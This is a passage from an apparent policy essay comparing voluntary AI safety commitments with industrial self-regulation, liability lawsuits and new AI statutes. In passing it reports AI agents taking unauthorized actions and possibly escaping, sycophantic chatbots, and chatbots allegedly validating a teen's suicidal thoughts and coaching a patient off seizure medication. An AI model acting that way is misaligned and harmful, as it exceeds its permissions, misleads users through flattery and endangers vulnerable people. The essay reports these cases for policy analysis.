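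The third part of the defence is that voluntary trials show lawmakers what works. Wildeford writes that airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations before the Federal Aviation Administration made such practices compulsory. He does not name a particular practice, so the example illustrates the argument more than it proves it, but the sequence is plausible. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a trial of this kind. If six people with employee-level access find problems that outside testing missed, a legislature will have a reason to require that access and a contract to use as a model. But legislators will learn this only if METR can publish what it finds, so secrecy weakens the defence much more than it weakens the critics' case.

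Wildeford himself thinks the sequence may be too slow for AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards. Safety law also tends to follow disasters. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. A global catastrophe might leave no opportunity to write a law afterward. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good beginning and should lead to binding rules.

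Some developers now make a similar argument. Dario Amodei has called for the regulation of all frontier companies in the United States. The dispute is therefore mostly about what to do until such regulation exists, and how much credit a company deserves for promises made before any law requires them.

### What happened to pollution under Responsible Care

King and Lenox could measure results because the US government had required factories above a certain size to report their toxic releases since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms until 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

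Chemicals differ enormously in how dangerous they are, so the researchers weighted each release by toxicity:

weighted release = pounds released ÷ pounds at which a spill requires emergency action

That limit is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The researchers then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and used the difference between actual and predicted emissions to measure how well the firm ran the facility.

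Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a method that in effect compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method had few changes in membership to analyse, because most members had joined at the start and few firms changed status later. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

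The chemical industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the same years, which began shortly before Responsible Care did. The fall is not evidence that the programme worked, because firms outside it were improving faster. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited mainly public pressure and more efficient production. AI companies' before-and-after figures also need to be compared with those of companies outside the process being judged. If every chatbot is getting better at refusing dangerous requests, one company's improvement is weak evidence that its particular process works.

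Dirty firms may join for reasons that also affect how fast they improve, which could distort any simple comparison. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect the pollution being measured. An early version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may persuade Dow to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to the programme.

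The method fails if Dow copies cleaner technology from one plant to the other, but that would make the programme look better than it was. The researchers instead found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so this increase amounts to losing between three and four years of progress.

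The exact figure deserves some caution because it depends on the sample and the method. The early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, measured pollution relative to a plant's size. It found no improvement on average, and an increase of 7–9% in only some of the calculations. But neither version found that the programme had reduced pollution, and nor did King and Lenox.

### The same programme and fewer accidents

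The result for accidents was quite different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data from the same period and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members to similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

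Critics can't fairly say that Responsible Care achieved nothing. Its results on accidents and routine emissions probably differed because a firm itself suffers much of the harm from an accident, through damaged equipment, injured staff and bad publicity, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine emissions. Firms therefore have a reason to follow shared advice about preventing explosions even without a threat of punishment.

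If that is right, voluntary AI processes should work best where failures hurt the developer. OpenAI has obvious reasons to stop its agents from escaping, since an escape can shut down its research and expose it to lawsuits. It has weaker reasons to correct a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users, because many users like being agreed with and the damage may never be traced to the company.

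### Outside certification made no measurable difference

The chemical industry changed the programme after the early criticism. Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council, as the trade association was by then called, said in 2002 that the council had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside party.

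Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after that change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. These results don't rule out a small effect from certification, but a large improvement should have been visible.

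This casts doubt on the expectation that the White House accord's external auditors will solve the problem. Andrew King had himself recommended outside checks, and in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. Pollution did fall in the Gujarat experiment, where independently assigned auditors measured the pollution itself for a regulator that could close a factory. Those conditions may have been missing elsewhere. A certifier may correctly confirm that a company has a good management system without affecting how much the company pollutes.

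### Why nuclear operators accepted more discipline

Defenders of self-regulation prefer the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each nuclear plant, and it keeps their reports confidential. If a plant falls short, INPO can go to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to changes in leadership or even a shutdown, according to CSIS. James Ellis, who led INPO, listed insurance rates among the ways of holding members to account.

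Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Utilities had an unusual reason to accept this. According to a document published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry recognised that the actions of any one utility affected all of them. Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance that the Price-Anderson Act also gives each operator a financial reason to watch the others, because a major accident at one plant obliges every other operator to contribute to the cost.

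The commission also backed INPO. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute closely and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such backing, and a member of its board described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had never expelled a firm for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

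Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to a news report that the Society of Environmental Journalists quotes. That record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it appears, because serious accidents are rare anyway and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own rules may explain much of it. Researchers also have no non-members to compare with, since all the utilities joined at about the same time, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise about concentrated industries in general.

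Government inquiries have treated INPO as an addition to regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would add to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The commission's final report kept this view, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

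Even INPO depends on companies' willingness to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups were balking at membership in April 2026. New companies with different technology and impatient investors may not feel bound by a bargain that older ones made after an accident in 1979, and AI has many more such companies.

### When firms follow through

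Comparing two industries can't show which of their many differences mattered. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) instead compared US industrial facilities that were all subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, to find out which ones improved after committing to police themselves.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

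The finding about threats seems to contradict King and Lenox, who think self-regulation may need explicit sanctions. Both can be right if the effect of a threat depends on when it comes. A facility that makes a promise to escape an immediate penalty gets what it wanted by making the promise, whereas one that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep it. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarises the research as showing that monitoring by regulators matters more than threats, and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs".

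This should affect how much credit readers give to AI companies' promises. Companies signed the White House accord during a period of lawsuits and public alarm, and if they signed mainly to relieve that pressure, they are less likely to follow through. The accord also provides for no regular government inspection, so the more useful of Short and Toffel's two conditions is largely absent. Their third result suggests that a company that has broken earlier promises deserves less credit for a new one, however well worded.

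### Which conditions AI developers meet

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | US nuclear power | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every firm takes part | No, about 160 of 1,500 firms | Yes, every utility with a plant | Partly; six companies signed the accord, without Microsoft and Amazon |
| Informed outsiders check performance | No, firms assessed themselves | Yes, INPO's teams and a federal regulator | Partly; strongest at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
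| Someone can punish a firm that falls short | The association could expel members but never had | Yes, up to closing a plant | Not under the accord |
| One firm's failure costs the others money | Through reputation | Through reputation and shared accident costs | Through reputation |
| Outsiders can measure the result | Yes, from compulsory public reports | Partly; INPO's grades are confidential | No common measure exists |

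Frontier AI developers have one advantage over the chemical industry: there are few of them. Their chief executives can meet in one room, and each company can see what the others release. But Rees thought INPO also benefited from regulation that limited economic competition between utilities, whereas AI companies compete fiercely for customers, staff and investors.

The strongest evidence supports combining informed outsiders with an authority that acts on their findings. Adding certification alone did not measurably help the chemical industry. METR's team at Anthropic is well informed, but no public body has to act on its report. CAISI could become that authority, but only with new powers and a remit wider than national security.

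These gaps don't all require the same solution. RAND, a research organisation, outlines four ways to make companies comply with AI security standards. They range from government enforcement for high-risk developers to self-regulation supported by shared intelligence and technical advice. One option in between is an industry consortium that certifies firms. The chemical industry's experience is a reason to doubt that a consortium would be enough unless it could impose penalties that its members feared.

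The last row of the table may be the easiest to improve. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because it relied on emissions data that the law required firms to publish. There are no comparable data for AI. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, but that number can't be compared with a rival's unless the rival has searched its own records as thoroughly and published what it found. Otherwise, a developer that looks hard for incidents will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look, much as careful reporting may have made some chemical firms seem dirtier than they were.

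## What law and liability add to voluntary processes

Courts and regulators can make it expensive for companies to break some promises, even promises that no law required. A company that misleads the public about its safety work may be breaking consumer law. If its product injures someone, a court can examine how the company designed and tested it. A legislature can also order companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns a company's own policy into a legal duty.

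### When a broken promise is deception

The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

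Suppose a company advertises that doctors test every model before release, then skips this testing for one. The claim is false, and patients may have relied on it. Deception law gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid such specific promises, because vague ones are much harder to challenge. It also does little when a company openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment.

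Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. Its complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 100,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

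In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction requiring OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, warn users of the risks at each login, stop offering the product to minors in Florida, and stop developing new models without independent approval. Florida argues that it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, without separately proving irreparable harm (WPTV, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The ban on marketing ChatGPT as safe follows naturally from a deception claim. The limit on developing models is much harder to derive from one, because a company can develop a model without telling consumers anything false.

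Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They say the company promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, and they want penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI answered that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards against content such as self-harm and violence, and that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

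OpenAI could also point to its system cards, which disclose many failures. The FTC's test considers how the intended audience would understand a claim, so the cards would be a stronger defense if that audience were software companies that read them before buying than if it were 14-year-olds, since few teenagers read them.

A company can also satisfy deception law by changing what it says without changing the product. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company risks fines if it breaks that order. State consumer lawsuits can go further and lead to changes in the product itself. Levy reports that in August, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, though that settlement concerned social media, not AI.

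### How courts judge testing and design

A company is *negligent* if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is injured as a result. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

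Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $5 million and would prevent about five serious injuries, each with a loss of $2 million. Skipping the test would be negligent, because the expected loss of $10 million is more than the cost of testing. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the numbers so exactly for a chatbot. But the formula explains why a developer's internal test results matter so much in court, since they are evidence of how likely the company thought the harm was.

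Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a company that follows it can still be negligent. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

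An AI developer might argue in court that none of its rivals tested long conversations with distressed users. A jury could take that into account and still find the developer careless. This reduces the risk that companies will protect themselves by agreeing on a low standard, but does not eliminate it, because a jury may well be impressed that every company did the same thing.

Under *strict product liability*, by contrast, the injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. For a design defect, courts commonly ask whether a safer design was feasible. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A careful release process therefore helps directly against a negligence claim but only indirectly against a strict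 liability claim, because a developer can test conscientiously and still sell a defective product.

Courts have not agreed on whether a chatbot is a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), some instead ask whether a particular feature behaves like the safety mechanisms or control systems that product law already covers. Litigation can also uncover information that few outsiders could get any other way. Chambers notes that even a defendant that eventually wins may first have to hand over its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments.

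### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had formed an intense emotional relationship with one of its chatbots. Her argument was about design. She told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the companies had built chatbots "to blur the lines between human and machine" and to keep children online (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

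Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 the federal trial judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case continue. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that she treated the mass-marketed app as a product and also allowed claims against Google, an upstream technology provider.

The ruling was important but limited, because a judge deciding whether a case may continue assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the boy's death, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. A settlement may compensate a family and persuade a company to change its product, but the next family would still have to argue the same points.

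### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and alleged that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts.

The plaintiffs say OpenAI used technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This is an effective way to argue that a safer design was feasible, because the plaintiffs don't have to invent one. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google.

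OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company as saying that, to the extent anything caused the death, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" contributed to it. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in that list. Under product law, makers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee, and it is very easy to foresee that a lonely teenager will ignore the terms of service. Causation is probably a better defence. The Raines have to show that the design contributed to their son's death, and OpenAI can point to other possible causes in his life.

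Bowen Wan's parents make a similar argument about design. They cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They say medication advice should have had an equally firm rule.

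A complete ban on prescription guidance would also have drawbacks. It might stop ChatGPT from warning a patient that quitting a drug suddenly is dangerous. But the family alleges that ChatGPT designed a day-by-day schedule for cutting a seizure drug to zero, and a rule against writing such schedules would be much narrower. The case also shows that publishing a policy carries legal risk. If the company had published no rulebook, the family would have had less to quote, although their lawyers could still have demanded its internal rules.

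In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and recommended that they be heard in that city. He paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In *Case Update*, the plaintiffs' group Tech Justice Law Project says the cases arise from GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same preliminary points repeatedly, but it does not decide who is right.

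In a separate set of cases, victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI told a Florida federal court in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The *Garcia* ruling came from another Florida federal court, but one trial judge's decision does not bind another.

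Liability is a slow check on AI companies because they can replace a model before a case reaches trial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app six months after the Raines sued, so any jury that considers its design will be judging a discontinued model. The verdict could still affect how companies test new models.

A developer may also worry that fixing a product admits it was defective. American courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. California makes an exception for strict liability, where a plaintiff can use the repair as evidence. Even in California, a developer takes a bigger legal risk by leaving a known fault unfixed, because the next injured user can prove the developer knew about it.

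### What the statutes require

Consumer law and injury claims mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The new AI statutes require companies to act earlier and draw heavily on the voluntary frameworks.

| Rule | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document every model; for the most capable, also test, reduce serious risks, protect the model and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement: August 2, 2026 |
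| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The attorney general; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |

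Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply with the act by signing the EU's voluntary *code of practice*, published in July 2025. A company that refuses to sign must still comply and must show this in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

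California's framework and incident duties turn several of the Seoul promises into law. A large developer must describe in its framework how it sets thresholds and reduces catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also send state officials summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, a stage of development that the 2023 commitments largely missed.

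But the company still writes the framework. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the duty to follow that framework, and it became a dispute over an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. The statute penalizes companies for breaking clear rules but does less to make them write clear rules in the first place.

As state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let developers choose to have their AI models certified by private bodies approved by the state. A certificate would have given them some protection in injury lawsuits. The bill changed in the legislature, so its latest text and status are worth checking. The original idea gives developers a strong reason to seek an outside opinion, but if they can also pick the most lenient certifier, it has the same weakness as Gujarat's old pollution audits. A certificate based on a poor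 test could even leave a victim worse off by protecting the company in court.

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A developer that complies in California should still read it, because states that copy each other's frameworks may choose different deadlines, auditors and penalties.

The three laws in the table mandate procedures and disclosure, but none sets a permitted level of harm, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers. New York came closest to a direct limit. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped that ban. Under the EU code, signatories are asked to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

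Legislatures can measure little about rare disasters, but a regulator could at least require every large developer to run the same test for bad medical advice and publish the results.

The statutes also concentrate on disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The eight killings in Tumbler Ridge fall far below that threshold. The families there and the parents of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan depend mainly on ordinary injury law.

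### The objections to binding rules

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued at a December debate that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state. Keith (2026) describes the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

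The objection that legal rules burden small companies is weaker against the frontier statutes, which exempt them. California's framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. The objection is stronger against rules that cover all chatbots, and against lawsuits, which have no revenue threshold. A ten-person company can face the same claim as OpenAI with far less money for lawyers.

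CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. More than nine-tenths of the estimated saving therefore depends on a guess about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate provides almost no evidence of what a framework law like SB 53 costs.

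Schruers also points out that some state laws require a service to verify users' ages while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information it would need to do so. This conflict is a real problem, but other differences between state laws are only inconvenient. For example, a developer can meet both New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one by reporting within 72 hours. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that Congress could adopt the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

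Legislatures are slow to revise laws, and a threshold based on computing power may miss a smaller model that later becomes just as dangerous. The EU partly avoids this problem by keeping broad duties in the act and details in the code. Colorado revised its law quickly, replacing its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department. But fast revision doesn't necessarily improve a law. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

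Weak enforcement may be the most serious objection. In 2025, Anthropic could have afforded California's maximum fine for one violation as easily as a $1 million audit, while the EU's fine of 3% of annual turnover would have come to about $138 million. A small fine can still hurt if it brings bad publicity or helps a plaintiff in another case, but alone it would hardly affect a decision about a major release. The California and New York rules also depend on regulators noticing a breach, and neither law puts inspectors inside the companies.

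### Where federal legislation stands

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. The main argument is over *preemption*, or replacing state laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump tried another route in December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

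The administration has also pressured legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A White House office called the bill "unfixable" in February, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers objected. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December debate, Keith reports. He used the complaint that laws are slow to revise as an argument against preemption, because a freeze would stop states from responding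 while Congress decided what to do.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, covering developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In its original form, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would leave generally applicable law in place, so the consumer and injury claims against OpenAI would probably survive.

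Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19 but has not released the full text. Under her *floor preemption*, the federal law would be a minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Deciding which state laws count as stricter could also be difficult if a state demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits.

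The November elections improved her chances. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. But a bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law that the administration opposes would therefore need a good number of Republican votes. Some Republicans may support one, since a new House caucus on AI safety plans to help write bills and one of its three chairs is a Republican.

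Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests of four chatbots, will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. She has announced that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, and CBS News reported that the hearing will also consider ways to improve safety. Hassan wants Congress to pass legislation quickly, but her announcement did not include a bill. The committee could use the hearing to ask the four companies for information missing from their written replies to GAO, such as failure rates from a repeat of the tests by someone the companies did not choose.
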